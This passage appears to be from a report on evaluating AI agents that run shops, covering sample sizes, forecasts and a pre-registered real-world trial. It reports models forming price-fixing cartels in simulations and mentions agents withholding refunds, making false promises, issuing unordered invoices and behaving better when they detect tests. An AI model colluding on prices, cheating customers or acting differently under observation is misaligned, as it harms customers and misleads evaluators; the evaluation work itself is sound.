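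Measuring conduct takes many runs too. In Andon Labs' internal simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 10% of the time. Sixty-three runs would be enough to settle a difference of that size. To show that a model withholds refunds less than 1% of the time, the evaluator would need about 300 trials in which it never withholds one. Replaying the refund request from a saved state of the shop takes much less computing than running 300 simulated years.

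Models may detect that these situations are tests and behave better than they would with real customers. The evaluator can make the situations less obvious by mixing them with hundreds of ordinary messages, but cannot rule out detection in a simulation.

### Recording forecasts

Each week, the agent records forecasts of its sales and cash balance, and sometimes of the effect of a price change. These forecasts don't count toward its score.

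Asking an agent for forecasts might make it plan more carefully and earn more. The evaluator can check this by requesting forecasts in only a random half of the markets and comparing profits between the two halves.

### A field trial with registered predictions

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term predictive validity for whether a score predicts performance in real use. Testing this requires real shops, and the evaluator should publish predictions before the shops open. Otherwise the evaluator can too easily find some measure on which the simulation was right. If profits don't match the simulated ranking, for example, revenue or the number of sales might.

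The registered document lists the expected ranking of the models, the probability that each model's shops will cover their costs, and the results that would count against the simulation. It also includes two rival predictions. One ranks the models by a general capability index, since a business simulation is of little use if it predicts no better than the index. The other is that every shop will lose money. That prediction would have been right about all 22 businesses in the two short trials by Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, so merely predicting losses would not count in a simulation's favor.

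The spread of losses in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench gives a rough idea of how many shops the trial needs. The standard deviation across businesses was $95 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $171 for Claude Fable 5.2, and their average losses differed by $113. Detecting a gap that size would take about 24 shops per model, compared with the five businesses each model ran in MMM-Bench. A trial of eight models would need 192 shops and, at $1,000 each, $192,000 in capital. Running it for three months would give customers time to return without outlasting most of the models.

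With eight models, the test can detect only a strong relationship. The correlation between the simulated and real rankings would have to be at least about 0.74 to be statistically significant. If it is weaker, the evaluator should say that the question is still open and add the next group of models, registering predictions in the same way.

The shops also need similar customers. When Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 at its Stockholm café, profit improved modestly. But Gemini had managed the café during the unusual publicity around its opening, so the change in profit can't show which model is the better manager.

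An online trial can avoid this. In the first stage, the evaluator buys advertising and sends each visitor to one of the shops at random, so every model gets the same kind of customer at the same time. In the second stage, the agents get equal advertising budgets and have to find customers themselves. If the agents succeed in the first stage but fail in the second, that would suggest the simulation predicts how well an agent serves customers but not whether it can attract any.

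The most serious argument against the trial is that real customers could lose money or receive false promises. Staff should approve large payments, stop invoices for work nobody ordered, and set money aside for refunds. Customers should know that an AI agent runs the shop. Each time staff prevent a mistake, they would also make the agent's results look better than they should. Staff should therefore record what the agent was about to do and estimate what it would have cost, and the evaluator should publish the profit with and without those losses.
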